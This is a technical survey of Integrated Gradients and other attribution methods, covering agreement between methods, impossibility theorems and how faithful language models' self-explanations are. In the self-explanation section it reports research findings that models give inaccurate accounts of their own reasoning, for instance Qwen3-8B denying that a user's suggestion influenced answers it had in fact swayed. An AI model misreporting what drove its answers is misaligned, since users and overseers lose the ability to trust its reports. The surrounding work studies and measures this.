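If the user wants IG scores, the IG attribution is the right answer by definition and any distance from it is an error. Schwarzenberg and colleagues had this purpose in mind when they trained networks, which they call Empirical Explainers, to predict the attributions of slower methods. Two of their four networks imitated IG. One worked with a BERT model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, the other with a RoBERTa model that sorted news articles by topic. (BERT and RoBERTa are small language models from 2018 and 2019.)

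They first ran IG on the training texts, with 20 steps for the reviews and 25 for the news. This gave them target scores for every token in about 25,000 reviews and 108,000 articles. They then copied the part of the trained classifier that turns text into vectors, added a new layer on top with one output per token, and trained the copy to minimise the mean squared error against the targets.

Once trained, the imitation needs one forward pass instead of 40 or 50. On the 25,000 test reviews, IG took 7 hours and 17 minutes and the imitation took 7 minutes and 14 seconds. Part of that gap arises because the imitation processed reviews in batches and IG processed them one at a time. Producing the targets and training the imitation took about 10 hours, so at these speeds the imitation would save time overall only after roughly 36,000 reviews.

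To judge the imitation's accuracy, Schwarzenberg and colleagues compared its average error with that of IG run with fewer steps. IG needed more than 5 of its 20 steps on the reviews, and 18 of its 25 on the news articles, to get closer to the target than the imitation did. The imitation could still make conspicuous mistakes. In one positive review, it gave a strongly negative score to the word "tormented", which IG had not highlighted at all. The researchers suspect that the imitating network had learned what such words usually mean for a review and applied this regardless of context.

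The comparison is inexact because the targets themselves approximate IG with sums of 20 or 25 steps. A small error also doesn't mean that IG explains the classifier well. Schwarzenberg and colleagues say that the evidence for the imitation's faithfulness cannot be stronger than the evidence for IG's, and they advise against using the imitation where an explanation must have guaranteed properties.

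Text that describes an IG heat map is a similar case. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web tool in which an AI model that reads images and text writes a plain-language account of a heat map. The software splits the account into single claims and checks them against the underlying scores, though it uses the same AI model to judge vaguer claims. For IG heat maps, 56 of 61 claims passed. This result measures how well the text describes the heat map, and it would be the same if the heat map misrepresented the language model.

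### IG in place of the model's reasoning

DevPath's *Ground-Truth Faithfulness*, a lesson in an online programming course, uses the practice in its simplest form. Learners score heat maps from plain gradients and from a smoothed variant, using top-k overlap and rank correlation. They have no ground-truth explanations, so the exercise has them assume that IG provides them. This assumption is fairly harmless for plain gradients, because IG was designed to correct their failure on flat stretches of the function, so a low score may point to a real defect.

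Research on attention relied more heavily on the comparison. Attention weights are numbers in many language networks that set how much each word contributes to the next stage of the calculation, and people often read them as explanations. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace tested this reading by computing Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, between attention weights and two other measures: gradients and the change in output when a word is left out. They found mostly weak correlations in recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time.

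In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020), Akash Kumar Mohankumar and colleagues trained recurrent networks so that the internal vectors for different words became less alike. Attention then agreed better with gradient-based attributions, including IG.

These two results are not equally strong evidence about attention. Jain and Wallace also experimented on the model by leaving out words, so their finding did not rest on gradients alone. Closer agreement with IG is, by itself, evidence that attention is a better explanation only if IG is reliable for these networks. Eidt and Feldhus write that the dispute over attention, along with other checks on attribution methods, led researchers to move from correlations to experiments that intervene in the model. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) still compares an attention-based method with IG to see whether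 attention picks out the words that matter for the prediction.

### Checking what language models say about themselves

Users can ask a language model to explain its own answer, either in prose or by listing the words that mattered. Such *self-explanations* are very easy to produce and may be wrong, so checking them against IG seems an obvious step, but few researchers do it. The main recent example is *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025).

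They gave multiple-choice questions to two of Meta's Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and had each model explain each answer five times. A prose explanation has no scores to set beside IG's, so they ran IG twice. One attribution shows how much each word of the question contributed to the answer, and the other how much it contributed to the text of the explanation. An explanation does well if it depends on the same words as the answer. They used 25 steps, half of Captum's default, and measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is the Pearson correlation of the two sets of ranks. (It would be 0.5 in the five-token example.)

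On a set of everyday-reasoning questions, the larger model's explanations averaged 0.42. The worst of the five averaged 0.34 and the best 0.49. With LIME in place of IG, the average was 0.18. The scores were almost unrelated to whether the answer was right.

Admoni and colleagues then trained the models to prefer the best-scoring of the five explanations to the worst. With IG as the measure, the smaller model's average score rose from 0.37 to 0.42 and the larger model's from 0.43 to 0.44. But when the trained smaller model explained the untrained model's answers instead of its own, the average rose by less than 0.01. Much of the improvement may therefore come from a change in how the trained model answers, rather than from better explanations of how the original model answered.

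The gains also disappeared when the models trained on IG were scored with LIME, the other attribution method. The larger model scored 0.18 and the smaller 0.19, about the same as before that training. IG and LIME ranked the same explanation first out of five about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings of five explanations would give the same figures on average, though Admoni and colleagues call the agreement moderate.

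They argue that the training did not just exploit quirks of one attribution method, because cosine similarity, an agreement score they had not trained on, also rose. This is weak support because both agreement scores use the same attributions, so a quirk in those attributions could raise both scores. They advise picking the attribution method whose assumptions suit the purpose of the evaluation, which leaves IG usable as a test of one particular notion of importance.

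A wrong explanation can also get a high score. *NeuroFaith* (2025) gives the example of a model that completes "The father of Carol Chomsky is" with a name. The model's internal states point to Noam Chomsky as an intermediate step, but its explanation leaves that step out. The answer and the explanation could still both depend on "father", "Carol" and "Chomsky", in which case their attributions would match.

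Few people use IG here, partly for practical reasons. IG needs gradients, and Madsen and colleagues note that many language models are available only through an interface that returns outputs. Even with full access, researchers have often settled for methods that need less computation. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024) uses attention, plain gradients, and gradients multiplied by the input, partly because these methods run on limited hardware.

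In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) used LRP and gradients multiplied by the input, and the highest scores often went to formatting tokens, such as the marker that opens a text. A model that lists the words behind its decision will not list that marker, so it would score badly against such a reference even if it named the right words. Admoni and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving formatting tokens out of the comparison.

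Brandl and Eberle also found that hiding the words a model had named lowered its confidence faster than hiding the words LRP ranked highest. That comparison favours the self-explanations, because the researchers hid the named words in whatever order produced the largest drop. The drop was less marked when they used a random order. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the self-explanation is wrong whenever it disagrees with an attribution.

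Most recent work on self-explanations changes the input and observes what the model does. One common test inserts a word and checks whether the explanation mentions it. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), the score is the correlation between how much the inserted words change the prediction and how much importance the explanations give them. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) rewards the model for mentioning the insertion if it changed the decision and for leaving it out if it did not. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tests whether models acknowledge that a user's suggestion influenced their answer. Before training, Qwen3-8B reported no influence in 97–98% of the cases where the suggestion had influenced its answer.

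Removing parts of the input works in a similar way. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B several documents with each of 200 questions and asked which document's removal would change its decision most. Removing the documents one at a time showed that the model was right on 26% of the questions. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) compares language models' rankings of sentences with SHAP's, but evaluates both with the same deletion tests instead of treating SHAP as the standard.

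Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, test whether an explanation helps someone predict a model's answers. They had a second language model guess how the first would answer another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first model's original answer. For Llama-3-8B, a sentence chosen by an attribution method raised the share of exactly correct guesses by 17 percentage points, while single highlighted tokens made no real difference. The model's own step-by-step reasoning raised the share by 24 points. But that reasoning also raised the share of correct guesses about other models' answers by 18 points on average, which means that much of its value came from information about the passage.

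These tests don't require IG or any other attribution to be right. But an insertion test gives no information about words that were already in the text, and deletion tests still give the model unfamiliar inputs.

### IG scores as a training target

Someone who trains a model on IG scores can judge them by the model that results. In *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025), a RoBERTa classifier first learns to sort users' requests by intent, and IG scores the words of the training texts. A new classifier then learns from scratch, with the loss

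$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{ce} + \beta\,\lVert a^p - a^s \rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong labels. In the second term, $a^p$ contains the stored IG scores, $a^s$ contains the new classifier's own scores, and $\beta$ sets the weight given to the match between them.

With five training examples per class, accuracy on a set of bank customers' questions rose from 74.0% to 79.1%, and accuracy on two other datasets rose by about 1.5 points. With the full training data, accuracy on the bank questions rose only from 92.6% to 93.0%, but accuracy on questions reworded to mislead the classifier rose from 70.3% to 77.9%.

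These results don't show that IG described the first classifier correctly. The same experiments used LIME scores from Llama-3-8B, a much larger and quite different model, and these raised the bank accuracy to 78.5% with five examples per class. Those scores explain Llama's predictions, so faithfulness to RoBERTa can hardly be the reason they helped. They seem to need only to point to words that are useful for the task. *Hybrid Attribution Priors* also warns that IG scores pass on the first classifier's biases, and gets its best result on the misleading questions, 85.0%, by mixing IG with two other sets of scores.

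Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, are similarly cautious. They prefer IG to plain gradients because of its axioms, but state that they do not assume it is totally faithful. Their training pulls a classifier's attention weights toward its IG scores, both on the full text and on a copy with the lowest-scoring words masked. Explanations of the trained classifiers did better on tests that delete the top-ranked words or keep only those words. The training also made the classifiers less sensitive to small changes in the input, so the improvement cannot be attributed to IG alone. Once attention has been trained to follow IG, agreement between the two is no longer evidence that either is faithful.

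Researchers can also use IG to choose what a model learns from. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) uses it to rank the segments of long written-out reasoning before training on them selectively. The method adds up the absolute IG scores of a segment's tokens and divides by the square root of the segment's length, so that segments do not rank higher just for being long. It also measures how consistently the scores within a segment point in one direction.

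*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* trains models to explain themselves, and finds the most influential word by blanking out each word in turn instead of using IG. A 13-billion-parameter model was trained to name that word when asked what had decided its judgement of a text's sentiment. Blanking out the word it named changed its prediction in 14% of cases before training and about 26% afterwards. Some improvement was to be expected, because the training target and the test both rely on blanking out words, but the trained model still names a word that fails the test about three times in four.

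## The view that no attribution method may grade another

If IG and DeepLIFT rank the words of a sentence very differently, their agreement score is low whichever one the researcher calls the reference, so the score alone can't show which is wrong. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) want researchers to stop grading attribution methods this way, a practice they call "agreement as evaluation" and trace to the dispute over attention.

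Jain and Wallace were more careful than many who followed them. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), they wrote that gradients should not count as ground truth, and that how strong a correlation ought to be is subjective. They argued from a comparison in which gradients and the leave-one-out measure agreed with each other much better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on Kendall's tau on average. This made attention look like the outlier. Others then presented closer agreement with a few established methods, including IG, as evidence that they had made attention more faithful.

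### Is there one ideal explanation?

Grading an attribution method by its agreement with a reference assumes that an ideal ranking of the words exists and that the reference comes close to it. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, also singles out this assumption. Neely and colleagues doubt it because a ranking captures only a small part of what a network does with a text, and many rankings may do so equally faithfully.

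A simple example supports this view. Suppose a review contains two words, either of which is enough for the network to classify it as positive. Deleting one of them changes nothing, so neither word matters by that measure. But both matter a great deal if importance is measured by adding a word to a neutral text, since either one would make the classification positive. Both measurements are correct, so a researcher who used one to grade the other would wrongly find a serious error.

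Neely and colleagues also point out that people often can't say which word should rank highest, for example when two words together make one sentence contradict another. This argument is weaker because it concerns plausibility, and a network could have a definite order of importance even where people do not.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves a related theorem about explanations that imitate a network with a simpler model, such as a linear one. However accurate the explanation is in one neighbourhood of an input, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d$. Here $d$ is the smallest worst-case error that any model of the simple kind could achieve over all inputs. Two explanations of the same input could therefore disagree while each is accurate in its own neighbourhood. But the proof constructs the second neighbourhood along a line from the input to the point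 where the explanation's error is largest, and that point may be far from any input the user cares about.

### Five methods on the same predictions

To see how much established methods agree, Neely and colleagues trained two kinds of text classifier on five datasets. One was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads text in both directions, and the other was DistilBERT, a small transformer. Two of the datasets, SST-2 and IMDb, contain film reviews to classify as positive or negative. The other three contain sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether one sentence implies the other or whether two questions are duplicates.

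They trained each network three times from different random starts and explained 500 test items per dataset with LIME, IG, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. They also ranked the words by attention, and for DistilBERT they combined the attention weights from all its layers. Because Grad-SHAP is based on IG and Deep-SHAP on DeepLIFT, they left those two pairings out of their averages.

Tau averaged 0.27 between the five methods and 0.17 between the methods and attention. A tau of 0.27 means that two methods put about 63% of word pairs in the same order, when chance alone would give 50%. The average between methods was 0.43 on the BiLSTM and only 0.11 on DistilBERT. On SST-2, IG agreed with the others as follows:

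| IG compared with | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-SHAP | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| Deep-SHAP | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| LIME | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Attention | 0.11 | 0.05 |

Agreement also varied with the task. On the BiLSTM, IG and DeepLIFT agreed at 0.87 and 0.73 on the two sets of reviews, but at only 0.25 to 0.50 on the sentence pairs.

Grad-SHAP's fall is odd because the method is closely related to IG. It estimates the same kind of integral from randomly drawn points, and it can average over several baselines. Neely and colleagues used the padding token, which fills unused positions in a text, as the baseline. With a single baseline, the two methods estimate nearly the same quantity, so some of their disagreement on DistilBERT may be numerical error.

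### What low agreement shows

Neely and colleagues conclude from the low agreement on DistilBERT only that the five methods are not interchangeable. They reject the premise that agreement measures a method's quality, which would imply that at most one of the five comes near the ideal. Their data don't show whether many rankings are equally faithful or whether one ranking is best and most of the methods miss it, because agreement would be low in either case.

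The data undermine the comparative argument against attention on DistilBERT, but not on the BiLSTM. On the BiLSTM, the methods' agreement was 0.43 with each other and 0.18 with attention. On DistilBERT, it was 0.11 with each other and 0.17 with attention. Averaged over the five datasets, DeepLIFT's agreement there was 0.22 with attention and 0.11 with IG. By the reasoning that made attention look unreliable in 2019, attention would be at least as trustworthy on DistilBERT as the methods used to judge it.

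Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a path, a way of perturbing the input and a definition of an absent feature. Otherwise, they write, it reflects those choices rather than the model. That goes too far. The table applies the same methods to two networks, and IG's agreement with DeepLIFT falls from 0.87 on one to 0.05 on DistilBERT. Since only the network changes, the fall shows that DistilBERT's attributions depend far more on the choice of method.

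Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, found the same dependence in medical images, using two methods other than IG. They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes and measured how much each network's heat maps changed during the last stage of training. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 had the most stable maps, with an average overlap of 0.78 between the earlier and later versions, compared with 0.70 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201's maps were more stable than InceptionV3's, with an overlap of 0.69 compared with 0.64. All three networks classified the images about equally well, so if a hospital chose the one with the most stable explanations, its choice would depend on the method.

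In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists said they ran into such conflicts day to day, so agreement between methods can be reassuring. *XALIGN* (2026), which compares TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME, treats agreement as a practical sign that an explanation is not an artifact of one technique, though not as proof that it is correct. This is reasonable if the methods have different weaknesses. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both compute Shapley values, so their agreement with each other is weaker evidence than the agreement of either with LIME.

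### Similar heat maps with a tau near zero

A follow-up by Neely, Schouten and colleagues, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), looked at what such low scores mean for single sentences. For one film review, all the methods except IG highlighted the word "technically", and the heat maps looked roughly alike, yet the average tau between them was 0.01. For a pair of sentences about people who "still need our help", the average tau was 0.05 and the methods highlighted different words. Nothing in the example indicates which of them is right.

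The film review is a good argument against tau, but it also weakens the evidence from the first paper. If maps that look alike can score 0.01, then an average of 0.11 on DistilBERT may overstate how much the methods disagree about the words that matter. Comparing only the top few words would avoid this problem, but Neely and colleagues object that nobody has a systematic way to choose how many. They also cite *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, which found that methods often disagree about the top features too.

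In their 2021 paper they recommended diagnostic tests. In the 2022 paper they suggested that people check whether explanations match their own intuition for the use at hand, possibly alongside such tests. A match with intuition is evidence of plausibility, so it doesn't replace the faithfulness test that they want researchers to give up.

### The reply: a better measure and a better-behaved model

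Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, defend agreement as one test among several. They blame much of the low agreement on tau. Their toy example is a more extreme version of the five-token example. Two methods agree that "great" matters by far the most in "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great", but rank the other six words, which all score close to zero, in opposite orders. Tau is −0.43, although the Pearson correlation is 0.99.

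They then compared the two measures on real networks, again a BiLSTM and DistilBERT, using four datasets of single texts and every method from the 2021 study except LIME. Pearson correlation was consistently higher than tau wherever the methods differed, and they take this as a sign that tau penalises trivial differences among unimportant words.

Part of the gap has a simpler cause, which is that the two measures run on different scales. If two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution, with no cluster of near-zero words at all, then

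$$\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$$

where $r$ is the Pearson correlation. For IG and DeepLIFT on SST-2 with the BiLSTM, $r$ was 0.54. The formula turns this into a tau of 0.36, and the measured tau was 0.35. On IMDb $r$ was 0.60, which would correspond to 0.41, but tau was only 0.28. IMDb reviews are much longer and contain more words that hardly matter, so there the complaint about tau probably has some force.

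Changing the measure doesn't remove the disagreement on DistilBERT, where the Pearson correlation between IG and DeepLIFT was between 0.20 and 0.27 on all four datasets. Neely and colleagues had also tried Pearson correlation on their own data and got results similar to those with tau.

The two studies also differ on how closely IG and DeepLIFT agree on SST-2 with a BiLSTM. Neely and colleagues report a tau of 0.87, while Jukić and colleagues report 0.35. The networks had the same basic design but started from different word vectors, and the experiments may have differed in other ways. How well two methods agree on one trained network is evidently a poor guide to how well they agree on another of the same type.

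The other half of the reply concerns the network. Jukić and colleagues suspect that methods disagree because the network's internal vectors for different words become too similar, which makes it hard to trace importance to single words. They retrained the networks with one of two added penalties. Conicity pushes each word's vector away from the average for the text, and tying keeps it close to the word's input vector.

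With tying, the average Pearson correlation on DistilBERT rose from 0.28–0.36 to 0.51–0.60. With conicity, it rose from 0.52 to 0.98 for the BiLSTM on one dataset but fell from 0.72 to 0.64 on another. These averages include closely related methods, such as IG and Grad-SHAP. Classification performance fell by at most about three points.

### How far the reply reaches

Developers can also train a network so that attribution methods agree about it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) added a term to the training loss that encourages plain gradients and IG to agree. On housing data, the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement also rose between methods left out of that term, for example from 56% to 79% for LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. On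 an electricity dataset, the added term lowered the network's accuracy by less than two percentage points.

Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features to the data to check that the explanations had not become meaningless. LIME ranked at least one of these features in its top five for 11.8% of inputs before the training and 9.1% after it. This rules out the possibility that the methods agree because they all give the same uninformative answer. It doesn't show that the scores of the real features are right, and the researchers say that consensus does not inherently make a model more interpretable.

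Both kinds of training produce a different network, so agreement between IG and DeepLIFT on the retrained DistilBERT is not evidence of which was right on the original. Retraining doesn't help someone who has to explain a network already in use. It helps a developer who can still choose how to train, but only somewhat. The choice of reference matters less where the methods agree, though they could all be wrong.

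Jukić and colleagues concede that using agreement as evaluation assumes most of the methods are close to the truth, and that nobody can verify this assumption. Unlike Neely and colleagues, they hold that a single trained network can have only one true ranking for each decision. The review with two sufficient words counts against this view, because the ranking there depends on whether importance means the effect of deleting a word or of adding it.

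One of their results fits that example. They expected the methods to agree most on texts that are easy to learn, but on SST-2 the average correlation (apparently for DistilBERT) was 0.24 for texts classified correctly in all five rounds of training and 0.36 for those classified correctly in two or three. They suspect that easy texts contain so much evidence for the right answer that small changes hardly affect the prediction. Several rankings may well be defensible in such texts.

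### Tests for what language models say about themselves

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, extend the doubt about reference explanations to the tests that might replace them. They argue that tests which remove or change input words do not suit language models' self-explanations. The same model can answer the same question differently between runs, and removing a comma can change its answer, so a changed answer need not mean that the removed word was important. A model's answer may also depend on its training rather than the text, so it may still report a sentiment after every emotional word is removed.

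This is an opinion paper without experiments, and most of its objections are arguments for better controls. Repeated runs and harmless rewordings would show how much a model's answers vary anyway, and a test could then count only larger changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that the result may be correct for a model that ignores the text, since an explanation may be unfaithful if it credits certain words and the answer stays the same without them. They would rather judge self-explanations by whether they help people act well, but add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. Some test of faithfulness is therefore still necessary.

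Using IG as the reference would not avoid these problems. If a comma can change the model's answer, it can change the IG scores for that answer too.

### What may serve as a reference instead

Neely and colleagues accept rank correlation with a reference when the reference is ground truth, and in 2022 they planned to build data that would provide it. Jukić and colleagues describe a variant that takes less work, in which researchers plant artificial words that trigger a particular class. This gives the truth for the planted words but not for the rest of the text. Chaszczewicz adds that a method that does well where the truth is known may not do well on real data.

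Where nobody knows the rule, one diagnostic test that Neely and colleagues recommend is to mask the words a method ranks highest and measure how the classifier's performance changes. That change is then the reference, with the usual drawback that the altered text may be unfamiliar to the network.

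## What the axioms do not guarantee a user

Completeness and linearity do not guarantee that an attribution shows how a model would respond to a changed input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that if the model can be any member of a moderately rich class, a method with both properties, such as IG or SHAP, may do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. People often make such inferences from attributions without testing the model directly, for example by masking a word. A loan applicant who sees a large positive score for savings may conclude that saving more would help, and an auditor who sees a score of 0 for age may conclude that the model ignores age, but the two properties justify neither conclusion.

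### Three models with the same score

Take a single feature $x$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, and compare three models:

| Model | IG score | Slope at 1 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| $2x - x^2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| $3x - 2x^2$ | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.88 |

All three models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Each has only one feature, so completeness requires IG to give that feature a score of 1. If $x$ is the applicant's savings, saving 10% more raises the first model's output, hardly changes the second's and lowers the third's. A user cannot distinguish these cases from the score, even with the outputs at the baseline and the input, because all these values are the same for the three models.

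An auditor also can't conclude from a score of 0 that a model ignores a feature. The function $4x(1 - x)$ is 0 at both the baseline $x = 0$ and the input $x = 1$, so IG gives $x$ a score of 0, but the function's slope at the input is −4.

### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone running a hypothesis test. There are two competing claims about how the model behaves near the input, for example that raising a feature slightly lowers the output ($H_0$) or that it raises it ($H_1$). The user sees the attribution $\varphi(F)$ of the model $F$ and applies some rule $h$, where $h(\varphi(F))$ is the probability of deciding in favour of $H_1$. If $\mathcal{F}_0$ and $\mathcal{F}_1$ are the models in the class for which each claim is true, the rule has a worst-case sensitivity and specificity of

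$$\mathrm{sens}(h) = \inf_{F \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\varphi(F)), \qquad \mathrm{spec}(h) = \inf_{F \in \mathcal{F}_0} \big(1 - h(\varphi(F))\big)$$

A perfect rule scores 1 on both. Someone who ignores the attribution and picks $H_1$ with probability $p$ has a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1 - p$. According to the theorem, no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can beat this:

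$$\mathrm{spec}(h) \le 1 - \mathrm{sens}(h)$$

The proof needs only two models with the same attribution $\varphi$, one for which $H_0$ is true and one for which $H_1$ is true. The rule has to treat them alike, so its sensitivity is at most $h(\varphi)$ and its specificity is at most $1 - h(\varphi)$, which means their sum is at most 1.

For IG, such pairs are easy to find among models that add up a function of each feature, $F(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$. IG gives feature $j$ the score $f_j(x_j) - f_j(x'_j)$, which depends on only two values of $f_j$. One can choose any behaviour for $f_j$ near the input and then bend the function farther away so that its value at the baseline gives the desired score. The model class only needs to contain functions with such bends. A few straight pieces joined together are enough, and ReLU networks can easily produce them. IG fails here even though these models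 have no interactions between features.

The bend has to fit between the baseline and the neighbourhood that the two claims are about, so the baseline must lie outside that neighbourhood. If it were inside, completeness would tie the scores to the model's behaviour there, and the argument would fail. The usual baseline for images, an all-black image, is far enough away for almost any photograph. Averaging over several distant baselines doesn't help, because completeness then only requires the scores to sum to the difference between the model's output at the input and its average output at the baselines.

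The theorem concerns what a user can infer from an attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, as IG does. Sarpong and Commey misread it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) does prove a conflict between requirements. It shows that in a network made of linear pieces, a list of one score per feature cannot be complete and also depend only on the piece that contains the input. With $D$ features, each piece has $D$ slopes and an intercept, which is one number more than the list can hold. IG is complete, so its scores can also depend on other pieces.

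### Common tasks and a direct test

The theorem covers several tasks for which people use attributions: describing the model's behaviour near the input, finding which change to a feature would improve the outcome (recourse), and detecting whether the output depends on a spurious feature, such as a watermark in an image. The toy function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ shows the problem with the third task. It is flat around an input of 2, but IG gives $x$ a score of 1 there. The function $x/2$ gets the same score at the same input, though it isn't flat anywhere.

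Bilodeau and colleagues propose instead to define the task and then run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. If the applicant wants to know whether 10% more savings would help, two runs are enough, one with the current savings and one with the higher figure. Questions about a whole region around the input take more runs. By a standard statistical bound, about 18,400 random samples are enough to estimate the share of nearby inputs that get the loan to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however many features there are. That is far more than the 50 gradients Captum computes by default, but the guarantee applies to the question the user asked.

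### How much trained networks can bend

The theorem describes what can happen for some functions in a rich class, and this may not happen for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues concede that the structure a model gains from training might make attributions more useful in practice.

This reply works better for some of the three functions than for others. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed IG because of functions that rise and then level off, like $2x - x^2$, and the fireboat classifier's output largely follows this pattern. Defenders of IG who treat levelling off as common when they criticise gradients can't dismiss it as unusual when they answer the theorem. A reversal like the one in $3x - 2x^2$ requires a sharper bend, and the proof doesn't show how often trained networks have one.

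How misleading a score can be depends on how fast the gradient changes. Suppose that it changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. Dividing a feature's score by the feature's change gives its average slope along the line, and this differs from the slope at the input by a limited amount:

$$\left|\frac{\mathrm{IG}_i(x)}{x_i - x'_i} - \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}\right| \le \frac{\beta}{2}\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

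For $2x - x^2$, $\beta$ is 2 and the distance from the baseline to the input is 1, so an average slope of 1 guarantees only that the slope at the input is between 0 and 2. The actual slope is 0, the lowest value the bound allows. If a model is nearly linear and the baseline is close to the input, the bound is tight enough for IG to approximate the local slope. In a ReLU network, the gradient can jump at a kink, and no finite $\beta$ exists if the line from the baseline to the input crosses a kink with different slopes on either side.

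In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) develop this dependence on simplicity into a general theory. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions on a random sample of other data points, beyond what the user could infer from the output alone. Plain gradients are not informative in this sense if the model may be any differentiable function, even when the size of its gradient is limited. They become informative if the rate at which the gradient changes is also limited.

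For example, adding tiny wiggles to a linear function hardly affects its predictions but can give it any gradient at the input. SHAP fails in a similar way on decision trees of unlimited depth, but not on trees of limited depth. Collecting more explanations doesn't help in the failing cases, because the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations.

The argument extends to IG when there are at least two features. A second model can match the original inside a thin tube around the line from baseline to input and differ in any way outside it. Both models then have the same IG scores for that input. Randomly drawn data points almost never fall exactly on the line, so the tube can be thin enough to miss all of them, and the second model's predictions at those points could be anything.

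These results show that dropping an axiom takes a method outside the 2022 theorem without giving its users any new guarantee. *Prospector Heads* (2024) presents an attribution method designed to avoid completeness and linearity because of that theorem. But plain gradients aren't complete either, and they are just as uninformative on rich classes as the methods the theorem covers.

Günther and colleagues accept explanations as heuristics for exploring data and debugging code, but worry about settings where people need to rely on them. Their proofs cover tabular data and a user who wants to rule out functions with certainty. They leave a high-probability version to future work. A developer who knows from experience that similar models are smooth has more information than their theorem assumes.

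Simplicity is not always enough, though. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, ask whether one contribution per feature can predict what happens when any subset of features is switched on. Take $x_1 x_2$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). Either feature alone leaves the output at 0, and both together raise it to 1. If the contributions are $a$ and $b$, the errors over the subsets add up to

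$$|a| + |b| + |1 - a - b| \ge 1$$

No choice of scores for the individual features can avoid this error, but a single score of 1 for the pair eliminates it. You et al. prove similar lower bounds for somewhat larger polynomials, with error that grows exponentially with the number of features. Their bounds are for networks that build their predictions from such contributions, but the same arithmetic applies to scores computed afterwards.

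*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a limit for strongly correlated features. Two equally accurate models may rely on different members of a correlated pair. A ranking faithful to each model must then change between them, so a ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the pair unranked. The proof checker Lean has verified the four-line proof. An IG ranking from one training run is therefore a poor reference for explanations of the next.

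### The question IG answers

A second reply to Bilodeau and colleagues is that they test IG on a question it was not designed to answer. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) distinguishes two kinds of attribution for a single prediction. Global attributions describe a feature's effect on the output relative to a baseline, while local ones describe how the output responds to tiny changes around the input. IG is global. Each of the three functions rises by 1 between baseline and input, and $x$ accounts for the whole rise, so a score of 1 is correct for all three.

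A user can just as easily make the opposite mistake and treat the model's sensitivity to a feature as the feature's effect on a prediction. In a regression example in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024), plain gradients gave scores close to 1 to three features with linear effects, regardless of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction being explained. These scores described the model's sensitivity well but were a poor measure of the features' effects.

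*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) therefore recommends comparing local and global explanations separately. DevPath's exercise mixes them by grading plain gradients, which are local, against IG, which is global. For $3x - 2x^2$ at $x = 1$, the gradient is −1 and the IG score is 1. Both are right despite their opposite signs, but a learner following the exercise would mark the gradient wrong.

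This reply successfully defends IG's correctness, but it also means that a user with a local question can't rely on IG for the answer. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare explanations to summary statistics, which need a stated link to the question someone wants answered. The average slope used to compute an IG score doesn't show the slope at the input, just as a correct average income doesn't show how incomes are spread.

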